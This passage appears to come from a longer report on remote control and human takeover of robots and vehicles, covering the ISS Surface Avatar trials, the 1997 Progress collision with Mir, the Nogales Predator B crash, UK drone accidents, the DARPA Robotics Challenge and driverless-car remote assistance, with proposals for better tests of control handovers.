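The astronauts' questionnaire answers were more positive. On a seven-point scale, both gave the lowest possible score for how much the video quality had interfered with their work. Yet Seidel and colleagues listed the low frame rate among the main difficulties of picking up the screw. The astronauts may have answered more favourably because they were relieved to have succeeded, so tests should also record failed attempts and the time taken.

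In the final and most ambitious session, on 24 July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots for two and a half hours and finished every task, including the optional ones, according to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025). ESA's robot dog Spot searched for sample containers by itself while Kim used Justin to carry them to a lander. When Spot failed to grasp a container, it detected the mistake, tried again and succeeded, according to ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*.

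Kim then used Interact to put Bert down outside a cave, where one of Bert's legs jammed. The ground team had caused the jam deliberately to give Kim an unexpected problem. Kim had the robot try different gaits and rated each one until it found one that worked on three legs. Of all the problems in these trials, this comes closest to the rare, unannounced fault that a good test needs. But Bert could lie still while Kim thought, so Kim was under little time pressure.

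When an operator commands several robots, the time spent on one also adds to the delay in seeing the others. If an astronaut works with Justin for 30 seconds before looking back at Spot, the astronaut's last view of Spot is more than 30 seconds old, even though the link delay is only 0.8 seconds. A test of a robot team should therefore record where the operator was looking as well as what was on the screen.

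| Trial | Operators | Robots | Round-trip delay | Control | Interruptions and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K10, 2013 | 3 astronauts | 1 rover | 0.5–0.75 s | Task sequences, single manual commands | Signal losses, a failed data connection |
| Rollin' Justin, 2017–18 | Several astronauts | 1 humanoid | About 0.8 s | Tasks chosen from a menu | Some operators found it limiting |
| Analog-1, 2019 | 1 astronaut | 1 rover with arms | Up to about 1 s | Manual, with force feedback | Poor video |
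| Etna, 2022 | 1 former astronaut | 1 rover with an arm | Not stated | Manual or automatic | Little use of automatic driving |
| Surface Avatar, 2022–25 | 7 astronauts | Up to 4 at once | About 0.8 s, plus up to 2 s of video lag with Bert | Manual to automatic | Missed grasps, joystick mix-ups, confusing commands |

### Faults when control changes hands

Some of the most instructive faults appeared when an astronaut switched from automatic to manual control. At first, the position of the astronaut's hand-held gripper directly set the position of Justin's fingers, from 0 for fully open to 1 for fully closed. If Justin's hand was at 0.5 and the astronaut's gripper was at 0.2, Justin's hand jumped open to 0.2 as soon as manual control came on, although the astronaut had not moved.

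Bauer and colleagues fixed this by keeping the robot's hand still until the astronaut's gripper reaches the matching position. In the example, Justin's fingers don't move until the astronaut closes the gripper to 0.5, and then they follow it. If the robot is already holding something, its hand stays locked until the astronaut deliberately unlocks it. As with the throttle stick of the drone that climbed to 734 feet, the problem was that a control position that was harmless in one mode became a command in another.

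Justin's rules for changing modes also limit when an astronaut can take over. The robot ignores manual commands until its current automatic action ends. If an action takes 30 seconds and the astronaut sees after five seconds that the robot's hand is reaching for the wrong object, the astronaut must wait another 25 seconds to steer it away manually. A separate stop command could solve this, but only if it worked during automatic actions.

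The rule does prevent the "tug-of-war" between pilot and software seen in drones, because every command goes through a single program that allows only one mode at a time. Waiting for an action to finish is reasonable for a robot alone in a mock Martian landscape, but much less reasonable for one working beside an astronaut.

The robots in the team also respond differently when the astronaut lets go of the joystick. Bert stops walking, but Justin keeps driving until it catches up with the virtual copy that the astronaut steers on the screen. Each design makes sense on its own, but someone who has just been driving Bert might expect Justin to stop immediately too.

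The robot's information can be out of date too. Leidner (2023), a DLR engineer, pointed out in a talk that a robot under manual control does not register the effects of its actions. If an astronaut uses Justin's arm to move a tool, the software may still list the tool at its old location when the astronaut switches back to automatic control. Leidner proposed having the robot infer such changes from its movements and its model of the surroundings. Testers should therefore examine handovers in both directions, including what the software does just after it regains control.

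### "Error Message: None"

When given a task, Justin first looks for a sequence of movements that would complete it. If it finds none, it stands still for several seconds and then reports a failure. *Cosmic Trouble Shooting* (Filthaut, 2023) found that the explanation could be as unhelpful as "Error Message: None". This confused astronauts, who had often been trained six months or more earlier.

These failures occur partly because of a shortcut in the software. To build the menu of tasks, Justin checks whether each one is logically possible, for example whether there is an object to pick up. It does not check whether its arm can reach the object without hitting anything, because that takes much longer and the menu has to change after every action. To keep the interface fast, Bauer and colleagues accept that the menu will sometimes offer tasks the robot cannot do. When one of these tasks fails,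 the astronaut needs to know why.

Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Cosmic Troubleshooting*, identified four common causes:

- The target is out of reach.
- The robot's head and body face different ways, which confuses the person looking through its camera.
- Something blocks every path.
- The robot is wrong about where it or an object is.

To make these easier to recognise, the team built a prototype display that shows the robot from outside, as in many video games. Sixteen DLR employees each spent 15 to 20 minutes controlling a virtual Justin, half with the usual camera view and half with the new one. They had to fetch and install a power cell and handle planning failures along the way. Workload scores averaged 24.5 out of 100 with the new view, compared with 41.0 with the usual one (*p* = 0.0023). In a separate online test, 42 people diagnosed failures from screenshots,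 and the outside view helped them identify causes and choose better responses.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Seven of the 16 employees belonged to the development team and 13 had used the system before. Many of them must therefore have recognised the new view as the intended improvement. None of the participants was an astronaut in orbit.

The outside view can also be wrong, because on a mission software would draw it from the robot's own model of its surroundings. If that model puts a rock in the wrong place, so will the picture. An astronaut can spot the error by looking through the robot's camera, where the outlines that the software draws around objects won't line up with the objects. The outside view should therefore supplement the camera picture, not replace it.

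The team studied only failures that happen before the robot moves. When Justin fails partway through an action, by dropping something or hitting an obstacle, the astronaut usually has to take over manually. Better explanations would help in these cases too, but the astronaut would still have to deal with an arm in an awkward position and perhaps a loose object.

### What a perfect record is worth

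After the final session, Alin Albu-Schäffer, who directs DLR's robotics institute, said that the project had achieved all the technical requirements for controlling complex robotic missions on Mars. The trials show that an astronaut can command several robots from orbit after little training, which was far from obvious in 2012, but they don't establish how often control would fail.

Bauer and colleagues counted six sessions up to 2024, and astronauts completed every task in all of them. Kim's session brings the total to seven successes in seven sessions, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% per session. The many commands within a session mostly came from one person on one day, so they aren't independent trials.

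The sessions were also easier than a mission in ways that running more of them would not change. Planners wrote tasks that they knew the robots could do. Bualat and colleagues acknowledge that K10's tasks needed little or no human help. Engineers stood by near the robots, and DLR's team had a checklist for restarting Justin in about four minutes. A crew orbiting the Moon would have nobody on the surface to free a jammed wheel.

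Drivers of NASA's VIPER rover will have a delay roughly ten times as long as in the station trials. NASA cancelled the mission in July 2024, after building the rover, but in September 2025 chose Blue Origin to deliver it to the Moon, with a landing planned for late 2027. VIPER's drivers will work on Earth, so they can rehearse without going to the space station. With a simulator like the one in NASA's lunar vehicle study, a team could collect hundreds of unannounced takeovers from VIPER's own drivers, including orders to stop that reach the rover mid-drive.

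## The 1997 collision of a cargo ship with Mir

Astronauts completed every task in the space station trials, so those trials are little help in understanding how remote control fails. The best documented failure of remote control in human spaceflight happened on 25 June 1997. Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed cargo ship, Progress M-34, towards the station by hand. The seven-tonne ship missed its docking port and punctured the station's hull.

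### Why the commander was flying by hand

Progress ships normally docked automatically using Kurs, a radar system that measured their distance and speed relative to the station. With TORU, the manual backup, a cosmonaut inside Mir watched a television picture from a camera on the ship and used two hand controllers to fire the ship's thrusters by radio. According to *Collision in Space*, a human-factors analysis from NASA's Ames Research Center, cosmonauts had previously taken over with TORU only within 200 metres of the station. Under the flight rules, they had to abandon a docking if Kurs failed while the ship was more than a kilometre away.

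The radio signals travelled only a few kilometres, so Tsibliyev worked with almost no delay. The accident is therefore evidence about manual control with poor information, not about delay. The handover to him was also planned, and he had days to prepare for it.

The test was meant to save money by having cosmonauts fly the whole approach by hand, so that the ships would not need Kurs. Each Progress burned up in the atmosphere with its Kurs equipment on board. Burrough (1998), in *All Heaven in a Rage*, reports that the Ukrainian makers of Kurs had raised the price by 400% and that Russia could no longer afford it.

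Sources differ on the aim of the test. *Collision in Space* says it was to find out whether TORU was safe and reliable at long range. The Stafford–Utkin Joint Commission, a US–Russian body that reviewed the accident, wrote in its *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999) that it was to find out whether a cosmonaut could dock without data on distance or closing speed. TORU would have had to meet both requirements to replace Kurs.

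### The near miss in March

Tsibliyev had tried a long-range docking on 4 March, taking control of the previous Progress when it was eight kilometres away. No picture appeared on his monitor, so he abandoned the docking and steered the ship away using what he and the others could see through the windows. The crew's guesses of how close it came to Mir ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

This clearly showed that a long-range approach could become dangerous if a single camera link failed. Because there was no picture, it did not show the risk of judging speed from one.

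The response to the near miss made the second test more dangerous. Burrough reports that part of the Kurs radar had been on in March, giving Tsibliyev the ship's distance and speed. Russian analysts decided that its signal had probably interfered with the camera, so they turned Kurs off completely for the June test. Tsibliyev was supposed to measure distance and speed himself with a hand-held laser range finder and a stopwatch, but the ship was not visible from Mir's windows when he needed to use the laser.

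Outsiders had little chance to object. Jim Van Laak, a senior manager of NASA's Mir programme, told Burrough that the name "TORU test" had sounded routine because cosmonauts had used TORU so often. Michael Foale, the American on board, heard about the test only a few days beforehand.

### The approach

Tsibliyev took control at a distance of about six kilometres. Burrough gives five miles (eight kilometres), but that matches the March attempt. The ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.0. He had to judge its speed from the size of Mir on the screen, using a grid drawn over the picture.

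An object's apparent size is roughly proportional to one divided by its distance. From that, it is possible to work out how much Mir would have grown on the screen in ten seconds:

| Distance | Growth at the planned 5.0 m/s | Growth at 6.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 m | 5% | 7% |
| 250 m | 25% | 35% |

At six kilometres, the difference between the planned and actual speeds was almost invisible, and it became obvious only when there was little room left to brake.

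The grid could not solve this problem. Suppose the ship is one kilometre away and approaching at five metres per second. The pilot measures the distance twice, 20 seconds apart, and each reading can be wrong by 5%. The ship moves 100 metres between readings, but the two readings could differ by anything from 5 to 195 metres. The pilot could therefore estimate the speed as anything from almost zero to nearly ten metres per second. Waiting longer between readings would reduce the error, but the ship would come 300 metres closer every minute.

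The real conditions were worse than this example assumes. The ship came from above, so its camera showed Mir against moving clouds. According to NASA's history of the programme, Tsibliyev later said that the station looked much like the clouds. Tilting the ship to keep Mir in view also made it go faster, because of where its thrusters were.

According to *Collision in Space*, Tsibliyev realised that the ship was approaching too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before the collision. He braked continuously and tried to steer the ship below the station. It was still moving at about three metres per second when it hit.

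These figures give a rough idea of how late he was. Covering 250 metres in 60 seconds means an average of 4.2 metres per second. If the braking was steady and the ship ended at 3 metres per second, it must have started at about 5.3 and slowed by about 0.04 metres per second every second. To stop completely, it would have needed

5.3² / (2 × 0.039) ≈ 360 metres.

Tsibliyev would therefore have had to brake about 20 seconds earlier, but the calculation is sensitive to rounding. If the minute was 50 or 70 seconds, the stopping distance would have been about 300 or 530 metres, respectively.

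### Eleven minutes to close a hatch

The ship struck a solar array and then the hull of Spektr, one of Mir's science modules. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, saw the impact through a window, so the crew knew which module to seal. Cables ran through its hatch, and the crew had to disconnect or cut them before closing it. They closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision. *Collision in Space* estimates that they would have had to abandon the station after about 28 minutes, while a recent article by Spry gives 23.

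Sealing Spektr also disconnected its solar panels from the rest of Mir. The Joint Commission puts the loss at 35% of Mir's power-generating capacity, but SpaceNews' *A frightening moment in the history of manned spaceflight occurred* says the station was left with about half its power. The figures may describe different moments, because the collision also set Mir spinning, which turned its remaining panels away from the Sun. With the instruments down, Foale estimated the spin by holding his thumb against the stars, and controllers in Moscow used his estimate to fire the station's engines and stop the spin.

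### The dispute over the cause

Energia, the company that ran Mir, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. Speaking for the company that September, Valery Ryumin said that Tsibliyev had departed from the written procedures by braking late and failing to cancel the ship's sideways drift (Cowing, 1997, *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*). He also said that Tsibliyev had continued the docking at 400 metres, when the ship was moving too fast, instead of making the station safe.

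Energia was right that Tsibliyev braked late, and 400 metres is close to the last point at which braking would probably have stopped the ship. Other evidence also suggests a piloting error. The record of thruster firings shows no sign that he tried to break off the docking, and in later simulations, many other manoeuvres would have avoided the collision, as would making no final manoeuvre at all.

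The conditions Tsibliyev worked under help explain his actions. The procedure required him to brake when Mir reached certain sizes on the screen, which he could not measure reliably. Controllers had told him to save fuel, and he had enough for only one attempt. Part of his pay depended on completing planned tasks, and he had already failed at this task in March.

The Joint Commission found no single root cause. It listed contributing factors including the experimental procedure, poor planning, and a safety review that left out some of the organisations involved. The crew was out of radio contact with the ground at the time of the collision, and the ship's braking engines were weaker than normal. The commission also criticised earlier reports for tending to blame one person or organisation.

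It was more cautious about fatigue, which it said "could have been a contributing factor". Tsibliyev had had two days off in four months, and the day before the test he had finished a 12-night sleep study that he said gave him insomnia. Russian doctors approved his participation, but Viktor Blagov, the deputy flight director, told Burrough that they were under pressure to do so. This makes fatigue a plausible factor, but nobody can know whether he would have flown differently if he had been rested.

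It is also uncertain how long he had gone without docking practice. *Collision in Space* gives four months and says the last session was just before launch, while the Joint Commission gives five and a half. The crew launched on 10 February and Mir had no simulator on board, so the gap must have been at least four and a half months.

In Spry's *We talk with astronaut Michael Foale about the 1997 Space Station Mir crisis* (2026), Foale says that the root cause was an attempt to save money and that it was unfair for Tsibliyev to carry all the blame. Foale is not a neutral witness because he was Tsibliyev's crewmate, but Energia was even less neutral because it had approved the test. The Joint Commission's members had not worked directly on the programme, although the two space agencies that appointed them wanted it to continue. The commission's account is the most convincing because it allows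 for the piloting errors that Energia identified and also explains why they were likely.

After the accident, several other cosmonauts flew a similar approach in the Russian simulator. Some missed the docking port and some hit the station. Only one braked successfully, and *Collision in Space* quotes Andrey Malikov as saying this was "because to some extent, he ignored the instructions". These results are weaker evidence against blaming Tsibliyev than they seem, because in many of the simulations the ship carried a badly off-centre load. That made it harder to control in a way that probably did not matter in the real accident.

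Tsibliyev had also bumped into Mir in January 1994, while flying a crewed Soyuz around it to take photographs. ESA traces that collision to a hand controller that someone had left switched on in another compartment, which disabled the matching one in front of the pilot. Like the drone faults, this was a problem with which controls were active, so the collision gives little support to Energia's view of Tsibliyev.

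### What a test on the ground could have found

Energia had tested the approach in simulation. Ryumin said that the crew had practised with similar starting conditions and that all the results had been good. Tsibliyev's results had encouraged the company to go ahead.

Those results were good partly because the simulator, according to the Joint Commission, did not show the Earth and clouds moving behind the station, which made the real approach harder. The pilot was also one of the best TORU operators, and he had practised months before the flight, when he was presumably better rested. Ryumin said that Energia had also relied on the past success of similar procedures. But manual dockings that began within 200 metres were poor evidence about one that began at six kilometres without radar.

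A better test would have used the same simulator with a moving background and a realistically poor picture. Several cosmonauts who had not practised for months would have flown the approach without distance data. The testers would have varied the starting speed and the strength of the brakes without telling the pilots. They could have learned from runs without a collision too, by comparing the distance at which each pilot began to brake with the distance needed to stop.

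Such a test could have been small. If the approach failed half the time, five independent runs would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. Even at a failure rate of 10%, 29 runs would have had a 95% chance. The actual failure rate is unknown, and the two long-range attempts on Mir don't help much in estimating it. Both failed, but for different reasons. Even if they counted as two trials of the same procedure, they would be compatible with a failure rate as low as 22%.

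This test is easier to specify now than it was in early 1997, because investigators have since worked out which conditions mattered. Still, the planners knew they had turned off the radar, and that alone was a reason to test how well a pilot could judge speed without it. A safety filter on the ship's commands could not have made up for the missing radar, because to limit the speed near the station, it would have needed the same distance measurements that the pilot lacked.

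The Joint Commission recommended that crews not normally attempt a long-range manual approach without data on distance and closing speed. It also called for a moving background in the training simulator, a simulator on board the station, contact with the ground during experimental dockings, and help for the commander from the flight engineer. Energia had left Lazutkin out of the operation on the advice of the cosmonaut training centre, and Ryumin admitted that this was a mistake.

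Cosmonauts still use TORU as a backup on the International Space Station. In 2009, Gennady Padalka took over a Progress about ten minutes before docking, when its automatic system failed to line it up properly, and docked it smoothly, according to The Register's *Space freighter flipped to manual for ISS dock* (2009). In March 2026, an antenna on another Progress failed to deploy. TASS's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026) reports that the ship approached automatically and hovered 180 metres away until the ground allowed the crew to take over. The station's commander, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, said that flying it was almost like the simulator. Because the crew took over from a hover, they didn't have to work out how fast a distant ship was already moving, which was the hardest part of Tsibliyev's task.

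Training now includes problems that the crew has to spot for itself. Rambler's *Космонавты миссии Crew-13 отработали ручную стыковку "Прогресса" с МКС* (2026) describes an examination in August 2026 in which two cosmonauts each flew four simulated dockings, some in sunlight and some in shadow. Instructors introduced faults, and the cosmonauts had to recognise, report and deal with each one while still flying the ship.

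## Failed takeovers in drones, rescue robots and driverless cars

Unlike the commander of Mir, who knew days in advance that he would take control of the cargo ship, the pilot of a US border-patrol drone had no warning when a display froze during a night flight over Arizona on 25 April 2006. The pilot transferred control to a second console, which cut off the fuel to the engine, and the drone crashed near Nogales.

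### A lever with two functions

The drone was a Predator B with a wingspan of 20 metres. US Customs and Border Protection owned it. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot, who flew it by radio from an army airfield. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings 18 months later.

The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a control station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the drone:

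| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. Under the checklist, the pilot had to set the second console's levers to match the first console's before a transfer. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. At 03:32:57 the second console took control with its lever in the middle, and the engine stopped.

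An engine warning appeared four seconds later, but the pilot noticed only that the drone was losing height. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains why the warning was easy to miss. The second console's upper display did not show engine data because camera operators did not need it. The lower display showed the warning among several others, and the same tone sounded for every fault. A technician heard the tone and assumed the satellite link had failed. The pilot suspected the second console had frozen too, although it was working.

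The pilot and the technician then switched off the ground transmitter to start the drone's lost-link routine, in which it climbs and follows a preset route until contact returns. This second handover, from the pilot to the software, also failed because the drone could not climb without an engine and its software could not reopen the fuel valve. The drone had already shut down the satellite link, which might have served as a backup, to save its battery. It glided out of radio range and crashed within about 90 metres of a house, hurting nobody.

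Telemetry stopped 126 seconds after the transfer. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if they had diagnosed the problem quickly. In July 2004, the crew of a very similar Coast Guard drone had restarted its engine after it stopped following a change of operating positions. That shutdown, almost two years before the Nogales crash, was also a warning that a transfer could cut off the fuel.

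Three test transfers, one with the second console's lever in each position, would have been enough to find this fault. The hard part would have been recognising that a camera control needed testing as an engine control. There was no Predator B simulator before the accident, so pilots did all their flight training on the real aircraft.

After the accident, engineers proposed a lock that would block a transfer when the levers disagreed. DLR used the same principle to stop Justin's hand from jumping open when an astronaut took manual control. But a drone's lock needs to work when the first console has frozen and may be sending old lever positions. It would be safer to compare the second console's lever with the actual state of the drone's fuel valve. The NTSB could not judge the proposed design because Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the details.

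The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, after 519 hours on an older model, the Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match. According to training records, the pilot had not completed the lessons on handover procedures, on the ground or in the air. Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a nearby hangar, and the pilot had to call for help on a mobile phone.

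### Two small drones and their original records

Chambers and colleagues describe two accidents, which they date to 2020 and 2022, to explain why drones need tests like SaFUZZ. They write that the operator in the first accident was initially unaware of a mode change. In the second, a commercial pilot reportedly lost control after a mode switch, and the drone hit a firefighting aircraft. The official records give different dates for both accidents and describe each somewhat differently.

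The first happened on 13 December 2019 in Wallsend, in the north of England. *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a 12.8-kilogram drone that was surveying a construction site automatically. Shortly after takeoff, magnetic interference made its compass disagree with its GPS. The drone switched to a mode in which it held its height but drifted with the wind until someone steered it.

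The pilot saw an error message but, instead of taking manual control, pressed the return-to-home button several times. That function could not work without a reliable heading. The radio link worked throughout, so the drone would have responded to the joysticks. At the reported speed of 13 knots, the drone drifted about 67 metres in ten seconds, which was roughly how long the pilot and an observer could still see it. It hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the error and fell into the garden.

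The same pilot had handled this change of mode safely some weeks earlier, but had already been steering with the joysticks, with help from GPS, and only had to continue. At Wallsend, the pilot had to realise that the automation had stopped and start flying by hand. A test that begins with the pilot's hands already on the joysticks would miss much of this difficulty. Both the pilot and the observer had practised the manual mode in training, but more than a year before the accident, and they had since flown mostly on automatic. The AAIB recommended that commercial operators make their pilots practise emergencies regularly.

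A clearer message might have helped at Wallsend, but reading a message takes the pilot's eyes off the drone. In Rugby in November 2021, according to the AAIB, a pilot working without an observer looked down to read two messages shortly after takeoff. One was a warning that the drone had lost its heading, with an instruction to fly manually. By the time the pilot had read them, the drone was out of view, and the pilot never found it again. Return-to-home did not work there either. A spoken warning would let a pilot keep watching the drone.

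The second accident in the SaFUZZ paper took place on 9 January 2025, during the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The paper dates it to 2022, which must be a mistake, because the news story it cites has the name of that fire in its web address. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), a man launched a drone from the top of a car park to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres, despite a ban on drones in the area, and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting plane with two people on board and made a hole in its wing.

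According to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025), the pilot was a game developer who flew partly out of curiosity. He wrote in a letter to the court that he had lost the signal and then all contact with the drone. Neither account mentions a mode switch. The case is evidence about a lost link and an illegal flight, but it should not count as a failed mode change unless flight data show one.

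Two more British accidents involved misleading or missing information. In February 2020, a drone began flying erratically over a London building site and hit a concrete structure. The AAIB thinks the drone had probably not stored its home point correctly, although the pilot's screen showed the point in the right place. The AAIB's *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022) describes a police drone that lost some of its power in November 2020 when a battery disconnected. The system did not make the consequences of this clear to the pilot. The drone drifted out of sight, lost contact and hit a house while landing itself.

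All these pilots started close enough to their drones that radio delay hardly mattered. A more distant operator would have the same problems and less time to solve them. The Wallsend pilot could see the drone for ten seconds. A six-second round-trip signal delay would have left only four seconds to notice the error and choose a response.

### Operator errors and robot errors in the rescue contest

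In 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, in which remotely operated robots had an hour to complete disaster-response tasks such as opening a door, using a drill and climbing stairs. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong and compared them with video of the event.

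The top six teams all reported major operator errors, meaning errors that led to a fall, a reset or long delay, or a failed task. Robots and their software also failed without operator error. Three teams had programming faults that caused falls or poor performance, even though they had tested extensively in simulation and on copies of the course. Other problems came from small differences between practice and the contest, such as a slightly longer drill bit. The teams took part in the survey voluntarily, and Atkeson and colleagues do not give a total for each kind of error, so their evidence doesn't show what proportion of failures operator errors caused.

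Atkeson and colleagues suspect that time pressure was partly responsible. Two teams from Carnegie Mellon University, one of them a joint team, took opposite approaches. One tried to finish quickly, and its robot fell. The other used almost the full hour on its first run, and its robot stayed upright on both days. They found no sign that any robot fell because it moved too fast, so they think hurrying mainly affected the operators. This is plausible, especially since the pilot at Nogales was also in a hurry. But the two teams used very different robots, and Atkeson and most of the coauthors belonged to the slower team.

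To guard against falls, that team's robot estimated the forces on its body and froze when it was about to tip over, often as a result of its own movements. Freezing gave the remote operator time to take over and rebalance it, which prevented several falls. The same design would suit a delayed link.

*NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a team's own report on the robot Momaro, describes a second run in which an operator triggered the wrong motion and the interface had no protection against dangerous commands. In the same run, the robot got caught on debris. The operators had never practised this, and they took so long to free it that its motors overheated. The team thought extra sensors at the front would have given the operators a better view of the situation, and suggested that the robot should pause automatically when something unexpected happens.

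Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation or formal verification would have made much difference, because both rest on assumptions that leave out too much of the real world. They are probably right about things like the drill bit, but they seem too pessimistic about faults in changing modes. The SaFUZZ team tried six simulated faults on a real drone, and four of them occurred there too. Atkeson and colleagues think more time on the replica course would have helped their own team. They also recommend simpler interfaces with fewer options and a way to undo mistakes. A simulation with real operators could test these changes.

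### Advising a driverless car

A remote worker can help a driverless car in two ways. In remote driving, the worker steers and brakes, so any delay in the connection affects every movement. In remote assistance, the car's software keeps driving and the worker only gives advice, for example by answering a question about a blocked lane or suggesting a way around it.

A car that asks for advice can often wait for it, so a late answer may only hold up traffic, unless the car has stopped in a dangerous place. A wrong answer can be worse because it may lead the car to drive on when it should stay stopped.

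Waymo has confirmed that one of its driverless taxis went through a red light in San Francisco in January 2024 after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider entering the junction fell but did not hit the car.

Collision avoidance only partly protects against a remote operator's bad advice. It may stop the car from hitting a moped, but not necessarily from entering a junction when it should wait. The car could check the traffic light before following an instruction, but if it asked for help because it could not read the light, it cannot make that check.

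Correct advice can also go out of date, for example if a traffic light changes before the instruction to proceed arrives. One solution is for each piece of advice to expire after a second or two, or as soon as the car detects a relevant change.

It is easier to test real people on advising a driverless car than on driving it remotely. A company could show its workers recorded scenes with known correct answers and count the mistakes. The scenes should appear unannounced during ordinary shifts. At 20 seconds per answer, the 3,000 correct answers needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 17 hours, which could be divided among many workers. The company would also have to give the car wrong answers in simulation, because the test with workers would not measure how the car responds to them.

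### Sorting the failures

Each of these accidents had several causes, so any classification is partly a matter of judgement. The table below groups them by what went wrong with control or information. It lists Nogales and Momaro twice because each had two separate failures.

| Mechanism | Cases | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls not matched at the handover | Nogales, first handover; probably the Coast Guard drone | Transfers with the receiving controls in every position |
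| Change of mode not noticed or not acted on | Wallsend; Rugby | Unannounced loss of GPS or compass, with pilots who usually fly on automatic |
| Old or poor information | London; Poole; Momaro in the debris | Wrong, missing or late data on the operator's screen |
| Unclear authority | The "tug-of-war" between pilot and software in HIFuzz | Commands from the person and the software at the same time |
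| Lost link | Los Angeles; Nogales, second handover | Loss of the link after something else has failed |
| Wrong command obeyed | Momaro's wrong motion; Waymo's red light | Deliberately wrong commands and advice |

Mismatched controls are the easiest of these failures to test for automatically, because the tester can try every position of the controls. They were the problem at Nogales, and also with the drone that climbed to 734 feet with its throttle slightly off centre. Failures to act on a change of mode are harder to test for. A simulated operator that always responds to an error message by taking manual control would have saved the drone at Wallsend, so the test would have missed the failure. Only a real pilot could have shown that people might keep pressing return-to-home.

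The only case classed as unclear authority comes from a simulation, but the problem isn't necessarily rare in real accidents. Investigators need a record of both the pilot's and the software's commands to recognise it, and many small drones crash without anyone publishing such a record. Authority among people was also unclear at Nogales. The checklist required pilots in both seats, while Border Protection said that a technician should act as co-pilot during a transfer. The pilot made the transfer without either.

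The Nogales lost-link routine shows why failures are worth testing in combination. The routine had worked on earlier flights, when the engine was running, so a test that only cut the radio link would have passed. To find the problem, a tester would have had to stop the engine and then cut the link, as a confused pilot did.

None of these cases clearly involved a command that was dangerous because of a long radio delay. That may be because most drones and rescue robots work close to their operators. Few systems have yet faced this danger, so published accidents are a poor guide to it.

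### What the human-error percentage counts

Chambers and colleagues write in the HIFuzz paper that human "errors" contributed to 65–85% of reported accidents in systems such as small drones. They cite four works for this range: a 1999 report on safety in health care, a chapter on human error in aviation, a paper on a simulation platform, and a hazard analysis of small drones. Some of the same researchers wrote the last two. The range therefore combines very different fields and is not a count of robot accidents, let alone failed takeovers.

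Human error "contributed" to an accident if it was one of the causes, whatever else went wrong. At Nogales, the pilot skipped the checklist, one lever had two functions, the console froze and the engine warning was unclear. In 100 accidents like this one, human error and poor design would each contribute to 100%, so the figure for human error alone would leave out the design problems.

Official findings can hide design faults in the same way. The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It lists the frozen consoles, poor maintenance and weak supervision as factors, but does not mention the lever's double function. A week earlier, the NTSB had told Border Protection in a letter that this design can cause an unintended engine shutdown. A researcher who built a database only from probable-cause statements would record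 Nogales as a human error and miss the finding most useful to engineers.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites a study that calls this problem a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator can absorb the blame for an accident that was only partly under their control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Operators can still be at fault. The pilot in Los Angeles flew out of sight in closed airspace, which was wrong however the controls were designed.

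The percentage of accidents involving human error also depends on how the work is divided. Suppose a robot's software meets 1,000 problems, solves 900 and hands the other 100 to a person. The person solves 90 and makes mistakes on the other ten, which become accidents. Human error then contributes to every accident, although the person prevented 90% of the accidents that the software could not. If better software handed over only 50 problems, there might be five accidents, and human error would still contribute to all of them.

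### Comparing missions with and without an operator

To find out whether operators make a system safer, researchers have to compare it with the same system without operators. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with a team of search robots in 16 outdoor and underground missions lasting ten hours in total. The robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors. An operator could direct them in some missions but not in others.

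The operators mostly let the robots drive themselves. For 70% of the mission time, they used a mode in which the robots chose their own tasks and the operator could assign extra ones or mark areas as important. The operators stepped in to send robots to promising areas or to guide them through places where the robots were likely to get into trouble.

With an operator, the robots found the first object sooner, found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events. But the teams with operators were slower to respond to information from the robots, perhaps because one person had to deal with reports from several machines. In routine conditions, teams with and without operators scored about the same for objects found, distance and coverage, so operators seem to have helped mainly in difficult situations.

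Robinson and colleagues also repeat a claim from earlier research that operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. This claim is compatible with their own results. Suppose robots have ten accidents in 100 hours by themselves but only four with an operator, who contributes to two of them. Operators would then contribute to half the accidents while reducing the total by 60%.

The missions are better evidence about operators than a collection of accident reports, but ten hours is too short to measure rare failures. The operators were also all experts, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Novices might have stepped in too early, as they did in Jiang's simulated tunnels.

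### The missing successful handovers

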